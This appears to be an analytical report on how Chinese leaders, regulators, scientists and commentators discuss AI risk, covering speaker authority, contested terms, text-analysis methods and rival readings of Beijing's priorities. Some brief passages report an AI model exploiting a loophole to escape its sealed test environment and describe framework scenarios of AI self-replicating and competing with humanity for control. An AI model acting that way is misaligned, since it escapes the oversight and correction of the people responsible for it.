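# What Chinese official and public discourse reveals about AI risk priorities

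## Who speaks about AI in China, and how researchers analyse it

Chinese discourse on AI risk consists of the speeches, plans, regulations, newspaper articles, expert papers and online posts in which people in China discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers study it to learn which dangers the country's leaders take most seriously. The possible dangers include politically unwelcome chatbot answers, faked videos, lost jobs, AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that escape human control. How leaders rank these dangers affects what China might agree to in talks with other countries.

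Researchers work from texts because they have little else. The leaders of the Chinese Communist Party deliberate in private, and foreign access to archives and policymaking bodies has shrunk under Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, according to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a guide to Party language from the research organisation RAND. Published statements from top leaders are also scarce. In April 2025 Xi spoke about AI to the Politburo, the Party's ruling body of about two dozen people. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, described the official summary as one of "precious few" direct statements by Xi on the subject. More speeches followed in 2026.

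Wang divides the Party's information into three systems. The first consists of classified papers, which researchers cannot access. In the internal system (内部, neibu), officials and scholars argue over proposals in papers with limited circulation. The results appear in the open system (公开, gongkai) once the leaders have settled on them. Officials and scholars may therefore be actively debating a danger internally even when public sources don't mention it.

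### The speakers, in order of authority

| Speaker | Typical texts | Who clears them | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party centre (the top leadership) | Party Congress reports, Central Committee decisions, summaries of Politburo sessions | Usually the Politburo | All Party bodies and, through them, the state |
| State Council (the cabinet) | National plans, the premier's yearly work report | The cabinet, in line with the Party centre | Ministries and local governments |
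| Ministries | Regulations, guidelines, drafts for comment | The issuing ministry and its co-signatories | Companies and users, if the text is a regulation |
| TC260 (the national cybersecurity standards committee) | Technical standards, the AI Safety Governance Framework | The committee, which works with the internet regulator | Nobody directly |
| Party press | Editorials, commentator articles, signed articles | Editors, under the Party's Propaganda Department | Nobody in law, but officials take the top ranks as guidance |
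| State think tanks | White papers, glossaries | The parent ministry or university | Nobody |
| Scientists | Papers, interviews, commentaries | The publisher or host institution | Nobody |
| Companies | Product statements, safety pledges | The company | The company, by its own choice |
| Internet users | Posts and comments | Platform moderators, under state rules | Nobody |

A document that the top leaders approve together outranks a remark by any one of them. According to Wang, the leadership gives instructions to a drafting team, the team researches and writes the document, officials send in comments, and the Politburo normally approves it. A Party Congress report receives several thousand suggested revisions over about a year. Lower Party committees must then hold study sessions on the leaders' decisions.

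Politburo study sessions are a less detailed source because Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary rather than a transcript. Roughly every six weeks, the members hear a lecture from an outside expert, and Xi then gives a speech. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarises the April 2025 session, only the second on AI after one in October 2018.

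A speaker's rank matters when interpreting Chinese statements about AI, as the 2026 "Two Sessions" showed. These yearly meetings of the national legislature and its advisory body published the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts such plans among the country's most authoritative documents. The only concrete AI risks in the new plan were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". At the same meetings, Qi Xiangdong, a delegate who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control. Analysts would describe China's position on AI that month very differently depending on whether they quoted Qi or the Plan.

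Among ministries, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led on AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025) point out in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the order in which ministries sign a regulation is one measure of their influence. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second to sign the 2023 rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images), ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan take this as a sign that growth had become a higher priority relative to control.

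A ministry's draft is weaker evidence than its final rule. The CAC's April 2023 draft of those same rules required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard that chatbots could not meet. Scholars published objections, the search company Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. Guidelines are weaker evidence still. In October 2025, the CAC and the planning agency issued guidelines on how government offices should use AI models, and described them as a "basic reference".

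TC260 sits between the regulators and the experts. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is a non-binding list of risks and countermeasures that it has updated yearly since 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats version 2.0 as an account of how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* stresses that the yearly updates let the regulator, the CAC, keep its influence without issuing new hard law. These readings are compatible, and under either one the Framework is not a statement by the Politburo.

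An editorial in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, carries more political weight than most ministry regulations, although it cannot take away a company's licence as a regulation can. Within the paper, editorials (社论) rank first and articles by an unnamed "commentator" (评论员) second; both express views that the Central Committee has approved. Articles under certain pen names, such as Ren Zhongping, also carry authority. An article under an official's real name carries less weight, however senior the official, because it commits only that person.

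Foreign reporters have often missed these distinctions. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites a Guardian headline in which "state media" urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in Global Times, a mass-market subsidiary of People's Daily.

Chinese think tanks and scientists cannot make binding rules, but their ideas can later appear in them. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" in which ideas pass from scholars, journalists and companies through the ministries into regulation. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, examines texts including a white paper on AI-generated content from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Creemers found that these texts follow a common structure, studying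 the technology, assessing its benefits and risks, and then advising regulators, which gives some hint of future policy.

Companies also influence policy. Tencent, which owns WeChat, popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators used it in the title of their 2022 rules. Internet users have the least authority, and platforms remove or never show much of what they write. Still, public anger over the working conditions of food delivery riders helped get protections for workers into the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

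### Set phrases

Party texts are full of set phrases (提法, tifa), fixed wordings that officials repeat exactly because, in Party doctrine, a different wording means a different policy. China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) says the Party never uses them carelessly. Wang lists four features of a tifa. It expresses a political judgement in unvarying words, comes from an identifiable leader or institution, appears in documents sent to Party bodies, and often reconciles two competing aims.

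The phrase that matters most for AI is "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全). A variant of it opens the October 2025 guidelines for government offices. Wang traces the phrase's history. In 2002 the Party leader Jiang Zemin declared development the Party's top priority. From 2014 Xi tried out phrases that gave security equal priority, but other leaders did not take them up, and the main collective documents of 2015 and 2016 kept development first. The leadership adopted the "integrated approach" phrase in 2020. Chinese newspapers used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021.

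That surge is an example of biaotai (表态), the practice of showing support for a leader's position by repeating the leader's words. Wang infers from the six quiet years that senior figures resisted Xi's proposal. The inference is plausible but hard to check while the internal papers stay closed, and Wang concedes that an analyst in 2014 could not have made it, because the silence became noticeable only once officials began repeating Xi's words. Similarly, if the Party centre has no set phrase for a particular AI danger today, that may reflect disagreement, indifference or a decision still in preparation.

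### The words in dispute

Much of the disagreement about Chinese priorities is over how to interpret a few words, the first of which is anquan (安全). The English translators of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) explain that it covers both safety, meaning protection from accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. They choose between the two case by case. Sheehan finds the same ambiguity in the 2021 algorithm rules, which require developers to file an anquan self-assessment that could be a "security" or a "safety" report. Anquan also covers content control. Before late 2022, Singer and Sheehan write, "AI safety" in China largely meant control over what AI systems told people; senior academics close to the government later argued for attention to catastrophic risks.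 More talk of AI anquan may therefore reflect more concern about AI escaping human control, or only stricter censorship.

"Controllable" (可控) is a standing official requirement for AI with at least four senses: under political control, secure, home-grown, and technically obedient. Two appear within a few paragraphs of each other in the April 2025 Politburo summary. Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system of AI chips and software, meaning one independent of foreign suppliers. Further down, he asked officials to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI itself, alongside systems for risk warning and emergency response. In 2021, an expert committee connected to the science ministry had used the idea differently, in ethical norms under which humans keep control of AI and bear final responsibility for it.

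Loss of control (失控) usually refers to AI systems that act outside human control in ways people cannot correct, but *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. The glossary grew out of a dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at the dialogue's February 2025 round in Munich, the two sides proposed 20 terms but exchanged definitions of only nine.

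Li Qiang, a scholar of military law (not China's premier), wrote the entry on loss of control. Li distinguishes a system that fails to follow rules or human intentions from humans losing the ability to manage it, and proposes a definition that either condition satisfies. Taken literally, the first condition covers an ordinary software fault. The official and expert passages Li collects on the subject differ widely. One passage of Framework 2.0 describes an AI that gains self-awareness, copies itself, acquires outside resources and competes with humanity for control, but its heading uses 脱离人类控制 (breaking away from human control) rather than 失控 (loss of control). The Framework does use 失控 for lost control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the danger is that a terrorist could get help from a chatbot. A keyword search for 失控 would therefore find the passage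 on weapons knowledge but miss the one on self-aware AI.

English-language analysts use two broader terms for the gravest dangers. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass harm, through misuse, such as building weapons, or through loss of control. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or its control over its own future. Some Chinese categories match fairly well. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, said in an interview published by the newsletter Pekingnology that AI risks fall into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, and called loss of control the most concerning. Some Chinese texts also mention human survival. Framework 2.0 includes a pledge to prevent loss-of-control risks that could threaten the survival and development of humanity. In a commentary on the CAC's own website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence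 Laboratory listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the Framework protects, after national security and social stability. The CAC's decision to publish the commentary is some evidence of official approval, but a researcher wrote it.

The hardest term to translate is 通用人工智能. Its first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the term can refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental tasks, or merely to AI with many uses, such as a chatbot. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) prefer "general purpose AI" because they think Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human thought. Context can show which meaning is intended. For example, when the founder of the AI company DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, he clearly means a system that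 matches people across most mental tasks.

Leaders give less context for what they mean. The Politburo used the term "general artificial intelligence" in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* sets out the case for reading it modestly, as AI that can do several tasks. It cites a People's Daily article from a couple of months later that referred to the Politburo meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI on that basis. Party newspapers regularly explain leaders' new wording in this way, so the article is good evidence. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, however, cites a definition in the state-run Economic Daily that also requires autonomy and creativity. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi, wrote in People's Daily of a transition from "weak AI to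 strong AI", but under Gao's own name, so the article may not reflect the leadership's view.

The choice of translation affects analysts' conclusions. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reads the term as AGI and concludes that pursuing it is at the top of the Party's technology planning. AI Safety in China also translates the 2026 Five-Year Plan's wording as "exploring pathways towards AGI development", but warns that the Chinese need not carry the English connotations and finds the phrase cautious. If the leaders mean only general-purpose AI, their interest in it does not show whether they expect machines that could overpower people.

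### Methods of text analysis

The simplest method is to count keywords. The word *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security") appears 54 times in the 2017 Party Congress report and 91 times in the 2022 report, and many commentators concluded that security had become more important. Wang rejects this inference, arguing that a phrase gains authority from its origin, its place in Party documents and its spread among officials, none of which can be shown by repetition within a single speech. A Party newspaper made the same criticism in 2012. China Media Project's *Buzzword Babble* (2022) raises the prior problem of choosing which words to count. Short words also appear inside longer terms, so a search for *anquan* finds passages on food safety and public security as well as AI. Counting works better when the analyst reads every hit, as AI Safety in China did with all 30 mentions of AI in the Five-Year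 Plan.

In hand coding, people read each text and label it according to written rules. A coder with the categories "misuse", "loss of control" and "privacy" would label the Plan's passage on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as both misuse and privacy. The Plan's call for "full AI lifecycle risk management" is harder to label, because one coder may read it as a general remark and another as an implicit reference to every risk.

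Researchers measure such disagreement as inter-coder agreement, usually with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 documents and each finds loss of control in 20, but only 10 of these are the same documents. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither marked, which is 80 per cent. Two people who each marked 20 documents at random would be expected to agree on 68 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Percentage agreement can be high even when coders agree poorly on a rare label, which matters because the gravest risks are often rare labels in Chinese policy documents.

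A topic model is a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each document as a mixture of the resulting themes. It does not need labelled documents. Run on ministry documents, it might put "chip", "computing power" and "self-reliance" in one group and "label", "fake" and "content" in another. The researcher chooses the number of groups and names them. A danger mentioned in one sentence of a long plan will probably not form its own group, so its absence from the results is poor evidence that nobody raised it.

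A trained classifier is a program that learns to sort text from hand-coded examples. Researchers might label 500 paragraphs as being about content control or not, let the program learn which wording goes with each label, and apply it to 50,000 more. Automatic sorting makes very large collections manageable. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, for example, used automated text analysis to classify 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017. The program also learns any errors the human coders made, and a program trained on ministry regulations may do badly on sarcastic online posts.

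In the newest method, researchers give the coding rules to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask it to label each text. This takes far less labour, but the labels depend on the instructions. For example, a model using the Tsinghua glossary's broad definition could reasonably label Xi's sentence about ensuring the safety, reliability and controllability of AI as a reference to loss of control, while a model told to look for machines that resist human correction probably would not. Careful researchers therefore have people label a sample of the same texts and report the agreement (kappa) between the model and the human coders.

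## Four readings of what China says about AI risk

Analysts who study the same Chinese speeches, rules and articles disagree about which AI dangers worry the country's leaders most. Some conclude that the fear of losing control of AI is sincere and has reached the top leaders. Others think that social stability, jobs and control of information matter far more to the leaders than catastrophic risk. Still others regard official talk of AI safety mainly as a way to win influence over global rules. The most cautious doubt that published texts can settle the question.

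In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes why China's priorities on AI risk matter in the United States. People in the AI industry often argue that America should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, that it can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The last step is a claim about Chinese priorities, and many of the people who relied on it told Thompson they were not experts on China.

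### Fear of losing control has reached the top

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, made the best-known case for this reading in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). He argued that worry about catastrophic risk began among China's leading computer scientists around 2020 and then moved up into policy. The scientists had unusual access to the government. Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that an AI able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people built countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI, joined two Western pioneers of AI on a paper that raised the possibility of human extinction.

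Sheehan's case rests on the claim that scientists' fears can reach China's leadership. Company executives dominate the debate on AI policy in the United States, but Chinese executives have less appetite and less room to do so, and academics fill the Chinese government's advisory committees. As an example, Sheehan traces the idea that AI must always stay under human control. Xue's committee wrote this in 2021, and in October 2023 Xi Jinping put almost the same words into a statement of China's principles for global AI governance.

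In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan noticed that the call appeared among threats such as unsafe food and drugs and biological hazards, while AI-generated content was covered in a separate section. He concluded that *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", could not refer to censorship here. This is a better argument than a keyword count because it uses the surrounding text to interpret an ambiguous word. It does not establish that the leaders had rogue machines in mind, and Sheehan did not claim that it did. The Party's official explanation of the decision dealt with jobs, privacy and international relations.

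Others made the claim more confidently. The Carnegie Council's 2024 podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* featured Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, and the hosts' summary described the government as "well-aware" of AI's risks and working on them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns for an international halt to building superhuman AI, has made its argument by collecting quotations. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), issued in April and revised in July and October, includes Xi's call at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai to "forestall loss of control". It also includes a 2025 speech in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore, and a 2023 speech in which China's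 ambassador to the United Nations asked that humans keep the ability to press a stop button.

MIRI offers the quotations as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI, and they support that claim better than they support any claim about how its leaders rank the dangers. The thirteen entries in the October version come from speakers of very different authority, from Xi down to a Tsinghua academic. Zeng Yi, a scientist who has warned of human extinction, appears in four of them. Premier Li Qiang's entry calls for a global governance framework and names no danger. In July, MIRI introduced Xi's words as a warning that AI "could escape human control", but the October version drops that description. Xi assumes that loss of control is possible, but he is calling for better safeguards, not predicting that they will fail.

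The most striking text in support of this reading is a November 2026 essay in the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, which warned that AI could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of recent Chinese statements, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The survey adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown.

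Chinese officials' reaction to American calls for a slowdown is harder to reconcile with sincere concern. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace of development. Within days a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering", and Global Times called it a "Cold War script". But *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, 2026) points out that Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and argues that the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it considers a proposal. The timing supports this explanation. In June and July, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media reported these statements, and the government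 did not comment.

Sheehan and Zhuang find scepticism rather than rejection in the wider Chinese technology and policy community. Some influential members also told the pair in conversation that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced AI systems and interested in a slowdown. Outsiders cannot check these conversations, but the speakers had no editor or censor to satisfy.

### Order, information and jobs come first

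Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist who covers Asian technology, took the opposing view in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke argued that officials in Beijing are less afraid of rogue machines than of people using AI to tear society apart, and cited an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published two days earlier. Chen put social stability first, naming deepfakes, foreign influence operations and "cognitive warfare", meaning efforts to manipulate how a population thinks. Cyberattacks that harvest personal data came second, and Chen did not mention human extinction.

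Chen's essay is weak evidence for a claim about the whole leadership. He heads a ministry whose job is to catch spies and counter foreign interference, so he would naturally begin with influence operations, just as a labour minister would presumably begin with jobs. The essay also carries only his own authority.

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, gave a stronger version of this reading in July 2025, when he criticized what he saw as wishful thinking among Western experts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. Scott Singer of Carnegie had described a December 2024 pledge by Chinese AI companies to test their models for safety as a sign of surprising agreement between developers in the two countries.

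Colville asked what those companies mean by "safety". He examined a standard for generative AI, released in March 2025, that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had helped to write. It lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of the Party's "core socialist values", and requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two only praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. He concluded that "China's first priority is control for political ends".

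This argument is hard to dismiss, because a company must meet the regulator's standards before it can launch a chatbot and faces no penalty for neglecting a voluntary pledge. But the standard covers what chatbots tell the public, and Chinese regulators would put political content first in any list they drew up for that purpose. A company's engineers can help write such a list and still worry about AI that deceives its operators.

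In France, Louis Puel (2026) argues explicitly in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI") that the Party cannot separate its race for AI from the need to preserve its own control. Fear of job losses also supports this reading. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that worry about AI displacing workers has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, "as best as we can tell", senior officials. The Party has also begun to worry about this anxiety. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Daniel Fu (2025) adds that a growing number of Chinese journalists, academics and policy experts think officials have overestimated AI. Their concerns include uncoordinated deployment, hype that may not bring growth, and harm to workers.

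Catastrophic risk may rank so far behind other concerns because Chinese companies believe they are not yet close enough to it. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that American developers discuss, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could encounter them. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories consider themselves fast followers who can borrow American safety work.

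Sheehan gave Thompson a different explanation. Americans have long expected AI to lead to machines that match human experts, and they ask whether each new incident means those machines are near. Chinese leaders see AI as a tool for improving many industries, without that endpoint in mind. So when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, people in Washington can see it as a sign that such machines are close, while people in Beijing see an engineering fault.

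If distance from the frontier explains the ranking, the ranking should change as Chinese models improve. Singer and Sheehan found a similar cycle, in which the balance between growth and control has shifted with the leaders' view of China's technological and economic position. Thorbecke's own emphasis changed within three weeks. In October, she wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Chinese policymakers "are paying attention", citing Framework 3.0, in which TC260 raised the possibility that AI could develop faster than people can control. She also reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in its sealed test environment, and argued that Xi's interest in order gives him a reason to cooperate on these risks.

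### Safety talk wins influence abroad

Chinese leaders want a large say in the world's AI rules, and they would struggle to get one if they never spoke about safety. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Chinese diplomacy has moved from selling infrastructure, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, to changing international norms to favour state control. In July 2025 Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Basu expects Chinese diplomats to use it to build agreement among developing countries and then take that agreement to the United Nations. The United States has made this easier by cutting its cyber diplomacy and leaving international bodies. So far, however, developing countries have bought Chinese technology without endorsing China's politics.

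Basu's argument explains why Chinese officials talk about governance, but not why they talk about loss of control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a reason in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech. Lu observed that AI safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks, if at all. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Lu argues, leaders who want to be credible abroad, above all in countries that might adopt those models, have to address the fears of foreign scientists and governments. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

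Chinese AI diplomacy also has a defensive motive. Researchers at the Dutch LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) concluded that it reflects a fear of isolation as well as ambition. Sheehan made the same point about the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 statement on AI risk that China signed alongside the United States and the European Union. The declaration imposed no new duties, and signing it ensured that China kept its place in international discussions.

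The best concrete support for this reading is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Eight months later, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest. They describe it as a platform for engaging foreigners, and its English-only website seems intended for the same audience. However, its members include laboratories that do real safety testing in China.

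Chinese writers make the same argument about the United States. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a commentary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong (2025) asks why countries keep competing when experts at one conference after another agree that AI may threaten human survival. Dong argues that countries and companies are competing to define the risk itself. People can measure a nuclear weapon's blast and fallout, but nobody can prove whether AI's greatest danger is mass unemployment, discrimination or takeover by a superintelligent machine, so each party promotes the definition that suits it.

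In Dong's account, Americans emphasise "existential risks" from "frontier models", the most advanced AI systems. That wording draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and presents American companies as both the source of the danger and the partners governments need to contain it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthiness, which extends their experience of regulating data. Individual companies also emphasise what suits them, as when Anthropic promotes "constitutional AI", a method of training models on written principles in which it claims special expertise. Dong argues that people settle on a story about risk first and work out the technical threats afterwards.

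Dong's critique extends to China's own slogan that AI safety is a "global public good," which the commentary describes as a story that challenges Western dominance. The view that China's safety language is strategic therefore has support from a Chinese author. Dong also insists that the dangers may be real however people define them. The commentary recommends giving up on a single global agreement and letting different systems of governance compete and learn from one another.

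State media applied the suspicion only to Americans. In the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted a telecoms analyst, Ma Jihua, who predicted that no American company would actually slow down, and a trade researcher, Li Yong, who called the talk of runaway AI a story that investors tell to protect their interests. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, the newsletter writer Zhou (2026) described all sides of the American debate as scrambling for the power to define "safety".

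A motive for saying something is weak evidence that the speaker doesn't believe it. Anthropic and Xi may both gain from warning about AI and still be sincere. To show that Chinese safety language is only diplomacy, analysts would need texts in which officials drop the subject when foreigners aren't listening, and there is some evidence of the opposite. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes in the DigiChina forum that Xi had already raised loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

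### The texts cannot settle it

Arcesati was nevertheless cautious about what Xi's July speech showed. The speech contained Xi's first known use of 失控 about AI specifically, and she thought it probably referred to systems that misbehave. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which could indicate worry about flaws in the models themselves. But neither the speech nor other policy signals made it clear to her that the leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. An essay in the Party's theory journal one day earlier suggested a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power. Neither text makes clear whether Xi worries about a machine that resists being switched off.

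Sheehan, whose 2024 article did much to support the opposite view, also told an interviewer from the China Media Project that "we don't really know" what Chinese leaders understand about AI. He suggested looking at whom they listen to. Yao, who has become an outspoken advocate of AI safety, received a personal letter from Xi congratulating him on 20 years of work in China. The letter shows that Xi respects him, but that could be for his computer science alone.

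Differences in vocabulary add to the difficulty. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose work Thompson and Thorbecke both cite, has found that Chinese scientists discuss self-improving AI in different terms from Americans. They tend to expect it to arrive slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than suddenly, through software. Foreign analysts who search for American phrases will therefore underestimate Chinese interest in the subject.

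The best argument for caution is that Chinese leaders would use much the same words under each of the other readings. A leader would tell officials to prevent loss of control whether they feared rogue AI, wanted to impress the United Nations, or took "control" to mean control by the Party. The texts are still enough to refute the claim that loss of control never enters Chinese leaders' thinking, and neither Arcesati nor Sheehan treats them as worthless. But they are much less useful for deciding how much the concern guides those leaders.

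### Where the readings part

Most of these readings are compatible. Sheehan, for example, has argued that concern about catastrophic risk reached China's top leaders, that fear of job losses rose sharply, that China had diplomatic reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, and that outsiders do not know what the leaders understand. Elmgren, Singer and Guest likewise see promising technical work in China but call the safety of advanced AI a "secondary priority" to development and growth. The readings conflict only when someone treats one as the whole explanation, for instance by claiming that the safety language is only diplomacy.

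The analysts disagree about what "control" means. Colville interprets the word through the regulator's content rules, while Sheehan relies on the words around it in a Party decision. If human control also includes the Party's control over information, as the theory journal's broader idea might allow, the same passage could be evidence of both fear of rogue machines and fear of dissent. Analysts would need to agree on what the word covers before counting more passages could help.

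They also disagree about how much weight catastrophic risk carries. MIRI's quotations show that leaders mention it, but not what they would give up to reduce it. Even in 2024, Sheehan thought leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and he noted that policy advisers liked to repeat a Party saying that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. A leader can sincerely believe this and sincerely fear loss of control. The two beliefs conflict only when safety measures would slow development, and officials can't tell from calls to "forestall loss of control" which should then take priority.

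Whether a text reveals its author's beliefs depends on its audience as much as its wording. Analysts who emphasise diplomacy discount speeches at international conferences. Sheehan and Zhuang put some trust in private conversations, where their contacts had less reason to perform. Xi's July speech falls between the two because he was addressing both officials at home and governments abroad.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest propose judging China by its actions. They reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what developers can publish. Even such measures might not settle the argument, because their motives can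 be unclear. Media reports suggest that restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models may be coming, and Arcesati could not tell whether the idea reflects real concern about alignment or worry that Chinese know-how will leak out.

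## How the leadership's wording on AI risk changed, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2026, China's top leaders kept asking for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" and began to ask for measures against "loss of control" as well. "Control" in their texts may mean the state's hold over AI or human direction of AI systems, and usually only the surrounding words show which. Because the texts are dated and repeat the same phrases for years, an analyst can see when a phrase first appeared, where the drafters put it and what they wrote around it. The texts can't establish what the leaders privately believe.

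| Date | Text | Phrase | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | "Safe, reliable and controllable" development | The state steers a new industry |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Guard against risks | No danger named |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "Always remains under human control" | People direct AI systems |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Oversight of AI safety | AI as a public-safety hazard |
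| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | "Gray rhino" | Fear of a race between countries |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Monitoring, warning, emergency response | Preparation for failures of any kind |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang in Shanghai | Humanity always controls AI | The 2023 idea again, for foreigners |
| January 2026 (full text in June) | Politburo study session | "Technology out of control" | Loss of control, but not of AI alone |
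| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Full AI lifecycle risk management" | Only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy named |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi to scientists | "Double-edged sword" | Harms already visible |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | "Forestall loss of control" | Loss of control of AI, no scenario given |

### 2017 to 2022: a technology the state can steer

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Early in the plan, the council warned that AI might change the structure of employment, unsettle law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, and it called for "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) development. In a later section on regulation, it told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

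None of these dangers involves a system that resists its operators. "Controllable" here meant that officials could keep the industry within bounds, and it could hardly have meant much more. According to Singer and Sheehan, leaders at the time thought of AI in terms of particular uses, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not yet see it as a technology that might transform everything. The internet regulator had only a marginal role.

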